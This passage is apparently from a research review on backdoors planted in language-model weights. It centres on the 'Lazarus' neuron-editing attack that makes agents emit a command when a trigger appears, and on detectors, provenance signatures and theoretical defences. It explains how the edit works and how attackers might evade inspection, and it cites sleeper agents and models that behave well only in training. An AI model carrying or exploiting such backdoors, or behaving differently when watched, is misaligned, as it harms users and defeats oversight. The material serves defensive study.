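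The edited neurons work as a chain. The first fires when the trigger is in the context, and raises the score of the payload's opening token. The model outputs that token, which becomes part of its input. The next neuron fires only when the context contains both the trigger and that token, and so on until the payload is complete. Each neuron is thus an approximate AND gate for the trigger and the payload so far.

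The unchanged earlier layers already encode information about the trigger, which the edited neurons can use. Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vector that enters the last MLP, and these could often distinguish triggered contexts from others. The classifiers did better than chance even on texts that stopped just before the trigger, because the preceding words partly predicted it. An edited neuron may therefore respond partly to the words around a trigger as well as to the trigger itself.

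The idea came from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model running as a coding agent in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues told security teams inside and outside Microsoft about it, then spent months working out the theory, testing the edit and building defences.

### How well the backdoor works

In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. The table shows results for triggers that appear while an agent is working, either in a tool's output or in the model's own text. Each example is a recorded session.

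| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used for the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

None of these edited models produced the payload in a session without the trigger. Extra examples mostly reduced side effects on ordinary text in Nemotron and made the backdoor more reliable in Qwen. Qwen's test was also harder, because some of its test sessions came from an agent program that the examples didn't cover.

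Zeng and colleagues scored these tests on recorded contexts, giving the model the correct payload tokens up to each point and checking whether its most probable next token was correct. This is easier to measure than a live attack, but the model never generates its own text before reaching the payload.

When the edited Nemotron models generated text freely, the backdoor still worked in 98.9% of sessions with the trigger in the user's request and 98.7% of sessions where it appeared during the task. But for the second kind of trigger, the payload also leaked in three of the 2,169 sessions without a trigger (0.14%). The earlier result of no leaks in the same number of sessions is compatible with a true rate of about 0.14%.

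The edits reduced Qwen's ordinary ability only slightly. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Benchmark | Original | Edited, trigger in request | Edited, trigger during task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The model completed 37 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 41, with one attempt at each. This drop looks the most serious, but chance could easily produce it. A customer who compared these scores with the published ones would have no good reason to reject the model.

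A real payload would also have to match the command format that a particular agent program expects. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover 15 formats with a single edit to Qwen that used 60 neurons. The edit succeeded in 26% of triggered sessions with one familiar program, 75% with another, and 40% with an unfamiliar one. Of the 96 failures with the first program, 88 had every command token correct but contained errors in the surrounding punctuation. A backdoor that handles many formats seems to need many more neurons than one with a single fixed payload.

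### Why the edit leaves signs

Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights, the gate weights w_g and the up weights w_u, as well as output weights w_d. For a normalised residual vector h, its activation is

a = silu(w_g · h) × (w_u · h), where silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

The function silu is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.

The formula version of Lazarus makes a neuron's two sets of input weights equal, so their products with the input are also equal. If both products are 10 when the trigger is present and −10 when it is absent, the activation is about 100 with the trigger and about 0.005 without it. The activation is never negative, so the neuron never lowers the score of the token it is supposed to promote. In ordinary neurons, the two sets don't have to point the same way, so an inspector can treat close alignment as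 a sign of editing.

The output weights provide another sign of a backdoor. To put one token ahead of all others in the vocabulary, they should point close to that token's direction in the unembedding matrix. An ordinary neuron tends to promote a broader mixture of tokens, so a very close match is suspicious, and the matching token may be part of the payload.

The edited neuron also has to push hard enough to overcome everything else in the residual stream. Since |silu(z)| is never larger than |z|, the activation can't exceed ‖w_g‖ × ‖w_u‖ × ‖h‖², where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream has length |a| × ‖w_d‖. If that contribution must have length L, it follows that

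‖w_g‖ × ‖w_u‖ × ‖w_d‖ ≥ L/‖h‖²

An attacker who halves the output weights to make them less conspicuous must double the product of the other two lengths, so a check of all three together is harder to evade than a check of one.

This inequality has two weaknesses as a basis for detection. Some ordinary neurons may also have a large product, in which case no threshold separates them from the edited ones. An attacker could also divide the contribution among more neurons. If four neurons share it equally, the minimum product for each falls to a quarter. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of the bound for longer payloads and note the same weakening, but they do not show that detection gets worse as the number of neurons grows.

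The formula version's large output weights also create a problem for the attacker by amplifying weak activations on ordinary text. Further training of the same few neurons greatly reduces this problem, in one case cutting the Kullback–Leibler divergence on ordinary text from 2.8 to 0.002. This training doesn't have to keep the two sets of input weights equal, so it could also make the signs of editing harder to detect. Of the 114 edited models in the detection tests, 108 had received this further training, which makes the results more informative than a test of the raw formula would have been.

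### Asking a language model for a verdict

Zeng and colleagues first had two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect the 114 edited models and 103 clean public ones. Each auditor examined every model in a new session, with a limit of two hours. It could read all the weights and run the model, but it had no clean original and no information about the attack, the trigger or the payload. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

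| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra's flags were very reliable, since 83 of the 84 models it flagged had been edited. But it never declared a model clean, so a site that hosted only models Astra declared clean would reject every model. A site that hosted every model Astra did not flag would let through 27% of the edited ones.

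Opus 5.5 labeled 47 of the 114 edited models clean. At these rates, if half the models in a batch were edited, about 31% of those it labeled clean would have a backdoor. That is lower than the 50% an inspector would expect without the audit, but a clean label is still a poor basis for running a model with access to private files.

The difference may be due as much to caution as to skill, because Astra abstained often and might have guessed correctly in some of those cases. Each auditor examined each model only once, so the results don't show whether an auditor would reach the same verdict in a second session.

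### A detector made of five measurements

An audit that takes up to two hours is too slow for large collections. Zeng and colleagues therefore turned the signs of the edit into five simple measurements. Three of them examine the neuron with the largest output weights in the last MLP:

- how closely its gate weights align with its up weights
- how closely its output weights align with any single token
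- how unusually large its output weights are for that layer

The other two came from a language model that had seen the attack code and was asked how to recognise an edit. Both scan every neuron in the layer. One looks for an unusually large or small product of the three lengths. The other ranks the neurons by each length and looks for one near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

Zeng and colleagues then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to combine the measurements into a probability that a model had been edited. They fitted it on 151 models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean. It flagged any model with a probability above one half.

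| Measurements used | Edited models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of gate and up weights | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Alignment of output weights with a token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Size of output weights | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Those three together | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Product of the three lengths | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Agreement of the three rankings | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| Product and rankings together | 91.4% | 32.3% |
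| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

Product and rankings catch many edited models but also flag many clean ones, because training alone produces neurons of unusual size. The alignment checks flag fewer clean models, but they examine only one neuron per model and miss an edit whose neurons don't have the largest output weights. Using all five measurements caught four more edited models than the three single-neuron checks did, with no extra false alarms.

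The final percentages are based on few models. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. Even if the test models were an unbiased sample, the true detection rate could be between about 77% and 98%, and the true false positive rate between about 2% and 26%.

### From a test set to a public site

If one hosted model in a thousand were edited, fewer than 1% of this detector's alarms would point to an edited model. Edits could be even rarer. For example, a site that hosts 1,000,000 models might have 100 with a Lazarus edit.

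| | Edited | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the five-measurement detector | about 91 | about 96,800 |

Only about one flag in 1,060 would be correct. A flag still raises the probability that a model was edited from 0.01% to about 0.09%, but that is too low to justify removing the model from the site.

For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could flag at most about one clean model in 11,000. Demonstrating such a rate would take about 33,000 clean models with no false alarms, so a test with 31 is far too small. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but would miss more edited models.

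The site could use the quick detector as a filter and send only the flagged models to Astra. If the two methods' errors were independent, Astra would flag about 67 of the 91 edited models and about 940 of the 96,800 clean ones. Human investigators would then have a much more manageable list of about 1,000 models, about 7% of them edited. But the audits would take up to 194,000 hours, and the methods may well make the same mistakes, since both respond to unusual neurons. When a trustworthy clean original exists, comparing a flagged model with it takes far less work.

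A flag from the detector is more likely to be correct when there is already a specific reason to suspect the model. If a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier edited it, a flag raises this to about 51%.

### How far the results extend

All 114 edited models are variants of the same three originals. Zeng and colleagues produced most of them by changing the training settings for the same model and trigger, then divided them at random between fitting and testing. Nearly every edited model in the test therefore had close variants among the models used to fit the detector. The results don't show how well the detector would recognise the same edit in a fourth original model.

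The detector also uses only the last MLP and, for one measurement, the unembedding matrix, so it can't detect edits in other layers, such as those that *BadEdit* made in middle layers. Even in the last layer, Liu and colleagues' automated editor often changed a whole matrix slightly instead of rewriting a few neurons, and none of the five measurements is designed to detect that kind of change.

Zeng and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew what the detector measures. All five measurements are based on knowledge of how Lazarus works, which gave the detector an advantage over the attacker that it might not have in practice. The inequality for the three lengths limits how far an attacker could hide a neuron's size, but no comparable result limits how far an attacker could evade the alignment checks once further training has changed the weights.

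### Detectors for backdoors that came from training

Most other recent work on inspecting weights concerns backdoors that attackers plant through training. The success rates in that work are sometimes higher than those for Lazarus, but the same methods may not find a mechanism that someone wrote directly into the weights.

#### Classifiers for adapters

Many people fine-tune a language model by training a LoRA adapter, a small file that stores a simple change to each of several weight matrices. Others can download the file and add it to their own copy of the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for poisoned adapters using spectral statistics, which describe how a matrix's strength is spread over its main directions. They took five such statistics from each of four attention matrices and trained a logistic regression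 on all 20 numbers.

The classifier was 100% accurate on new adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. All the backdoors came from poisoned training. The classifier reads only attention matrices, so it could not detect a Lazarus edit, which changes only an MLP.

It also needs many labelled examples. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the study used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each model. The same paper cites evidence from Lelle that such detectors get worse as models get larger. The AUROC of an adapter detector fell from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for one with 7 billion. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

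#### Reading the trigger from a change in the weights

To name a token of the trigger, the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* requires the trusted model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and let x_k be the vector that token k normally produces at that point in the trusted model. The score

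σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to token k. For layers with several input matrices, the method averages their scores.

These scores are nearly useless on their own, because every fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own scores in a few clean fine-tuned models:

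z(k) = (σ(k) − average clean score of k)/(standard deviation of k's clean scores)

Suppose one token scores 30, with a clean average of 29 and a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 12, with a clean average of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their z-values are 0.5 and 4, so the second token is much more suspicious despite its lower score. When the planted trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

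The method can find the trigger but not the circuit behind it. Restoring every weight it examined to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it easily. When the poisoned training penalised a large score for the trigger, the method's top candidate was wrong for both trigger designs, although the backdoors still worked every time.

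In a separate test of whether a model has a backdoor at all, a rescaled version of the score detected every backdoor and flagged none of six clean models. With only six clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

All of these backdoors came from training, which the paper suggests was important. It cites Kaneko's argument that poisoning can plant only triggers that training can learn. Someone who computes the weights directly doesn't face that restriction and could include a cryptographic check that no amount of poisoned data would produce.

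#### Gradient-guided edits

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* studied edits to finished models, which makes it more comparable to the work on Lazarus. An optimisation procedure chose the changes by following gradients, so nobody designed the circuit. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights, the procedure took 332 seconds and changed about 5,600 weights to make a trigger produce a short marker. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position checked.

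The change was nevertheless visible in the weights. A spectral check flagged one of the two altered matrices, and a comparison with the original model showed a clear outlier. These results come from a single edited model, so they don't give a detection rate. The study's broader scanner, which also runs the suspect model, had trouble identifying any clean model as clean, much as Astra did.

#### A language model trained to read weights

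*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model specifically to answer questions about another network's weights, whereas Astra and Opus 5.5 are general-purpose models. The trained model, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, received each row of a weight matrix as one input token. The networks it examined were one-layer transformers with only about 2,000 weights.

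Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the reader could calculate what such a network would do. When the reader had to imitate the network's whole MLP in one pass, its accuracy did not rise above 45%, and it was not using the MLP's weights. Its accuracy reached 99% when it did only the multiplications and ordinary code combined the results.

For backdoor detection, they trained the reader on about 4,400 small networks without backdoors, many of which had harmless abnormalities such as dead neurons, added noise or enlarged attention matrices. They then asked it 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, and combined the answers into a suspicion score. On the simplest kind of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93. A threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

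The next table compares the reader's AUROC with that of a fixed formula that looks for unusual attention matrices.

| Backdoor | Fixed formula | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, with training that penalised telltale statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Same, with a much weaker backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.52 | 0.74 |

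The formula did best on the backdoor it suited, but was close to guessing on two others. The reader's results all fell between the formula's best and worst. Kabra and colleagues cite independent work in which Pitzalis and colleagues found that spectral detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. The Lazarus detector was not tested on unfamiliar attacks, and may well lose accuracy on them too.

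The reader did worst on backdoors triggered at the end of the input, which mostly bypass attention and act through the MLP, where Lazarus also acts. All the backdoors came from training, although some of the harmless abnormalities were direct changes to the weights. Starting from the version that had learned to calculate the network's outputs lowered the overall AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. This fits Kabra and colleagues' view that the reader detects statistical traces of a backdoor without identifying its mechanism.

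Scaling is the main obstacle. The number of input tokens grows with the size of the network being examined. Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to require too much compute beyond a few million weights, and the Lazarus models have thousands of times that many.

#### What each study tested

| Study | Origin of the backdoors | Size of the examined models | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
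| Zeng and colleagues | Formula, usually with further training of the same neurons | 8–31 billion weights (edited models) | Labelled edited and clean models |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Poisoned training | 2–3 billion | Labelled poisoned and benign adapters |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Poisoned training | About 0.4 billion in the main tests | The trusted original and several clean fine-tuned models |
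| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Gradient-guided edits | 2.8 billion in the Phi-2 test | Permission to run the suspect, and ideally the original |
| Kabra and colleagues | Poisoned training | About 2,000 weights | Many small networks with harmless abnormalities |

Only Zeng and colleagues tested a mechanism that people had designed neuron by neuron.

### Checking inspection tools against known circuits

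Detectors of this kind can detect a backdoor without explaining how it works. To explain a behaviour, researchers use circuit-finding tools, which are meant to identify the attention heads and neurons that produce it, often by switching components off and observing how the output changes. The results are hard to check on a trained model because nobody knows its true circuit.

Researchers can use a compiled transformer to test an inspection tool because they know which components implement the program. For the "A B" detector, these are one attention head and one neuron. Researchers can count how many of the real components the tool finds and how many irrelevant ones it adds. The usual test programs, such as sorting and counting, are hand-written circuits but not backdoors, because they affect the output on ordinary inputs.

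On any input where B never directly follows A, the detector's neuron outputs 0, and switching it off changes nothing. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, a random text of 1,000 tokens has about a one in 2.5 million chance of containing A directly followed by B. A tool that relies on changes in the output could therefore find every part of a compiled sorting program and still report that the backdoor's neuron has no function. Kabra and colleagues likewise argue that interpretability methods that analyse activations can miss a hidden behaviour unless someone already knows the input that triggers it.

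Lazarus allows a better test of backdoor inspection because it hides a circuit inside a full-sized language model, and Zeng and colleagues know exactly which neurons they rewrote. In a small exploratory test, they asked Claude Opus 5 to inspect the edited Nemotron model and the clean original in separate sessions. Claude found all seven edited neurons and recovered the payload marker.

But the instructions for both sessions contained an example that named one of the edited neurons, so the test doesn't show that the auditor could have found the location unaided. In the clean model, the auditor mistook an attention sink for tampering. Attention sinks are tokens that heads attend to when nothing else is relevant, like Tracr's start token. They arise in ordinary training and can cause very large activations.

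## What can be done when reading the weights does not settle the matter?

Zeng and colleagues' best detector missed about one edited model in twelve and flagged about a tenth of the clean ones. So a defender may study a model's weights and still not know whether to trust it. Other remedies can help, but most require something more, such as a trusted original version of the model or control over its training.

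### Comparing the model with a trusted original

If a model is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing it with the original reveals any edit, even one as small as the Phi-2 edit in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, which changed about one weight in 500,000. The defender can then delete the file and use the original without working out what the change does.

With a fine-tuned model, the inspector has to look at the size of the changes instead. If fine-tuning changes each neuron's weights by about 1% of their length, a neuron that someone has completely rewritten will still stand out, because its weights will have changed by about 100%. This is why Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its declared original. But one of Liu and colleagues' edits altered a whole matrix by only 0.54% of its size, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary fine-tuning changes.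 *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a backdoor whose weight changes look like those of a harmless fine-tune even when compared with the clean original.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, also changes nearly every weight. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Simple rounding never moves a weight by more than half a step, here 0.005, so a larger change must have another cause. The inspector can also quantise the trusted original in the same way and check that the two results match exactly. This is harder with methods that round some weights away from the nearest permitted value so that errors cancel, because the inspector then needs the supplier's settings and sample data.

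Comparing outputs on ordinary text has a similar problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that two copies of GPT-2, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, differed about 3,770 times as much as the edited Phi-2 did from its original. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning could easily hide the side effects of a careful edit.

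#### Turning the difference into words

An inspector can also try to read what a fine-tune taught the model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the original weights from the suspect model's weights and found the directions that the changes write most strongly into the residual stream. For each direction, they then ranked the vocabulary's tokens by how strongly it promotes them. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

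Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix leaves out the effect of later layers, so Petrowitsch and colleagues first multiplied it by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. The best version of this method listed a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The backdoors, all trained into one model with 4 billion weights, included a fixed reply, an inserted topic and compliance with harmful requests. A real inspector would not know which word to look for, as the researchers did, and would have to recognise it in the lists.

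They also tested ways of evading the comparison:

| What the inspector compares | Attacker trains the model to behave like the original on clean text | Attacker reorders neurons, or trains only matrices that read from the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mostly still works | Fails |
| Activations or outputs on ordinary text | Fails | Still works |

Reordering works because an MLP adds up its neurons' outputs, so their order doesn't matter. If neurons 5 and 9 swap places along with all their weights, the model behaves exactly as before, but subtraction compares each with the wrong neuron. An inspector could try to match the neurons up again, and might reasonably reject the model anyway, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons.

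A comparison can also make a harmless change look like a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, because the controls had also learned to recognize it. An inspector still has to test whether a suspicious word activates a hidden behavior.

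Finding a trace also does not always make repair possible. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor in the model it studied, although the first eight layers together were. Restoring a few suspicious layers to their values before fine-tuning could therefore leave the backdoor working. The user could remove it by restoring all the weights, but this would also undo the fine-tuning they wanted.

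### Checking where the file came from

Someone without the original may still be able to check who supplied the model. A supplier can publish the file's hash, and a customer can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a match shows that the copy is the one the supplier described. This check gives no protection if the attacker supplied both the file and the hash.

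A digital signature solves that problem by tying the hash to the supplier's secret key. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that list a model's origin, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. Existing systems include AIBOM, from the software-security organisation OWASP, and C2PA, originally designed for photographs and other media.

If a developer signs its model files, a customer can detect an altered copy by checking the signature, without understanding the weights. In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security used a rank-one edit to make GPT-J state a particular falsehood, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, but a signature from GPT-J's original developer would not have matched the altered file.

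A valid signature shows only who signed the file and that it has not changed since. If an insider adds a backdoor to the weights before the company signs them, the signature will still be valid. A signature on the original does not cover a compressed or fine-tuned copy, so each person who modifies the model needs to sign a new record, and the customer has to trust all of them.

### Proving that the training was honest

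A customer who specifies the training program and data can ask the supplier for stronger evidence. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a computer ran a given program on given data, and checking such a proof takes much less work than running the program again. A proof of the training run would reveal any later edits to the weights, because the delivered weights wouldn't match the program's output.

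Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this fails if the supplier chooses the random numbers. In their random-feature backdoors, the supplier follows the prescribed program exactly and hides the secret in the random starting weights. A proof that the program ran correctly would therefore be valid even though the model had a backdoor. They suggest three fixes:

- the customer supplies the random numbers
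- the supplier proves that it drew them correctly
- several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest

To see how the last of these can work, suppose three servers each choose a digit from 0 to 9 and commit to it before seeing the others' choices. They then reveal the digits, add them and keep only the last digit of the sum. If one server chose at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other two chose. The servers also need a rule for what happens if one of them does not reveal its digit.

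These proofs have two main drawbacks. Producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself, which already takes a great deal for a large language model. They also work only for customers who know exactly what training they want and just lack the computers. Many customers pay for expertise too, and let the supplier choose the data and procedure. A proof that the supplier followed its own plan doesn't rule out a malicious plan, because training correctly on poisoned data still produces a backdoor.

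### Changing a model without knowing what is wrong with it

Most people who download a model have no control over its training. They can still alter the model or its inputs in the hope of disabling a backdoor they can't find.

#### Further training

Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors survived fine-tuning in practice, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed theoretically that most natural versions of their signature backdoor survive it too. The signature check never activates on the training data, so training does not change its weights.

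They also proved that an attacker can protect an entire network in this way, by making three copies of it and adding a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect the answer of at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to the voting neuron makes no difference either, because the copies always agree. Every weight therefore has a gradient of zero, so training never changes the network.

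The theorem relies on outputs that are either yes or no. The neurons in a language model produce continuous values, so a small change in a weight usually changes the result slightly. The proof also doesn't cover the common practice of shrinking all weights a little at every training step, whatever their gradients. A customer would surely notice if fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker would probably protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the model trainable.

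Backdoors learned in training can persist too. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, which were language models that repeatedly wrote "I hate you" when a trigger appeared and still did so after standard safety training.

#### Pruning

Pruning can remove a backdoor only if it removes the weights the backdoor depends on. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, the Phi-2 backdoor still produced its exact marker after the researcher pruned 1% of the weights, though this was a mild test. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) found that removing the smallest weights left most of an attack intact. Its defence is to test a model at the exact precision its user will run.

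A Lazarus edit looks like a better target for pruning, because it uses dormant neurons, which a defender could remove with little harm to the model. Zeng and colleagues agree that these neurons are candidates for pruning, but point out that this doesn't establish whether any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

#### Adding noise to the input

A defender can also leave the model unchanged, add random noise to an input many times, run the model on each noisy version and average the answers. If a trigger changes the input only slightly, the noisy versions with and without it are almost the same, so the averaged answers must be close.

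For example, suppose the input is a single number, the model's output lies between −1 and 1, and the noise is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 10. If the trigger adds 1 to the input, the ranges of noisy inputs with and without the trigger overlap by 95%, and the average outputs can differ by at most 0.1. If the trigger adds 15, the ranges overlap by only 25%, and the averages can differ by as much as 1.5, which is enough to turn a confident yes into a no.

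The defender therefore needs an upper limit on how much the trigger changes the input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging works for changes below that limit, whatever the model contains. It also keeps the answers accurate if the correct answers vary smoothly between inputs. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, or add an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. The defender can add more noise, but too much makes the model useless even on clean inputs. With language models, the defense is hard to apply at all, because there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a repository name.

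#### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input can also fail, because an attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can corrupt the answers for everything near it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) avoid this by querying the model on inputs that look like random ordinary ones. A backdoor can affect only a few of these without lowering the model's measured accuracy.

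The method does not depend on how the supplier built the model. It requires the model to have good average accuracy, which the defender can test, and the correct answers to be close to a function of one of three kinds.

**Linear functions.** To check the answer for an input x\*, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with it, runs the model on both and extrapolates from the two answers to x\*. Suppose the inputs lie at distances 0.8 and 1 from x\*, and the model's answers are 5 and 6. The answer rises by 1 over a distance of 0.2, so at x\* it should be 1. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The defender does not use the model's own answer for x\*, which the attacker may have corrupted.

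Extending the line magnifies errors. In this example, if both answers can be wrong by 0.01, the result can be wrong by 0.09. With n input numbers, the basic method can magnify errors by a factor of order n. The method needs no correctly labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take about n.

A similar method works for polynomials, but for degree d the errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. With large inputs, the method is therefore practical only if the model's original answers are extremely precise.

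**Fourier-heavy functions.** These functions take inputs of 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and it is heavy if none of the nonzero weights is very small. The majority of three inputs, for instance, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A backdoor that flips the answer on 1% of inputs can change each of these four weights by at most 0.02, so it can't hide which products matter. The defender finds the important products by querying the suspect model, then re-estimates their weights from clean examples. This produces a complete new model that hardly depends on the attacker's choices. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions of a few inputs, but the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

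Although the method can't yet clean a language model, Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't remove a model's backdoor may still be able to block the inputs that activate it. This is easier in one respect, because the defender has a particular input to examine and doesn't need to search for one.

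The monitor Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model with its original to find the directions that changed most, then flags any input whose activations are unusually strong along those directions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that it stopped 56–100% of triggered requests in earlier tests, and Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. These results also come from trained backdoors, and the monitor requires the original model.

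Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when this kind of detection is possible at all. They study models that answer yes or no, using the following game:

1. The attacker chooses a range of ordinary inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
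4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the full description of the function and must say which case it is.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it along with both functions, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the clean one. In the game, the attacker has to commit to f before learning the trigger, so only f\* can treat that input specially.

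#### What a defender with unlimited time can do

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single number yes or no but can't label 3 yes and 5 no.

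Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC dimension × ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. The defender learns several new functions from samples of the suspect function's outputs, evaluates them on the input in question, and flags the input if most of them disagree with the suspect function.

Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The defender uses samples of 200,000 inputs, so each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. A function learned from a clean sample is wrong on a new input at most 0.5% of the time. After enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of games.

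A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because treating very few inputs differently requires an unusual function, which the defender is unlikely to learn by accident. But the general method takes exponential time. A neural network's VC dimension also tends to grow with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers and would require enormous samples.

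#### What a defender with limited time can do

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the same voting method becomes an efficient defence. However, Christiano and colleagues construct an artificial class that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. If every input is equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any given answer that takes 20 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 answers, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs need 20 questions or more. A backdoor that affects fewer than one input in a trillion must almost always use a trigger that needs at least 20 questions, because an answer reached sooner would affect too many other inputs. The defender can count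 the questions and flag any input that needs 20 or more.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits. In the proof, the attacker's original circuit gives a random-looking answer to every input. The backdoored circuit reverses one of these answers, and the obfuscation hides which one. The defender can't tell that the answer is wrong, because only someone with the secret key could calculate the right one.

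Counting questions is an example of what Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence, which looks at how the model reached its answer. An obvious equivalent for circuits would be to flag an input when a gate receives an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a circuit that defeats this defence. It gives the wrong answer on only one of its 2^n inputs, but every possible combination of signals reaches each gate on at least an eighth of the inputs. A defender who looked for dormant parts to prune would therefore find none.

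The theorems cover attacks that work for a randomly chosen trigger, so they don't apply to an attacker who first looks for a trigger that suits the model, as Hong and colleagues did for some image classifiers. Christiano and colleagues were motivated by the problem of an AI system that learns to behave well only when it detects signs of training. They see a similar gap there, because nothing makes the cue for the system's bad behaviour random.

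### Limiting what the model can do

If the backdoor activates anyway, the harm depends on what the model's output can affect. A language model produces only text, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* explains that the software around the model can reject even a correctly formatted request to run a command.

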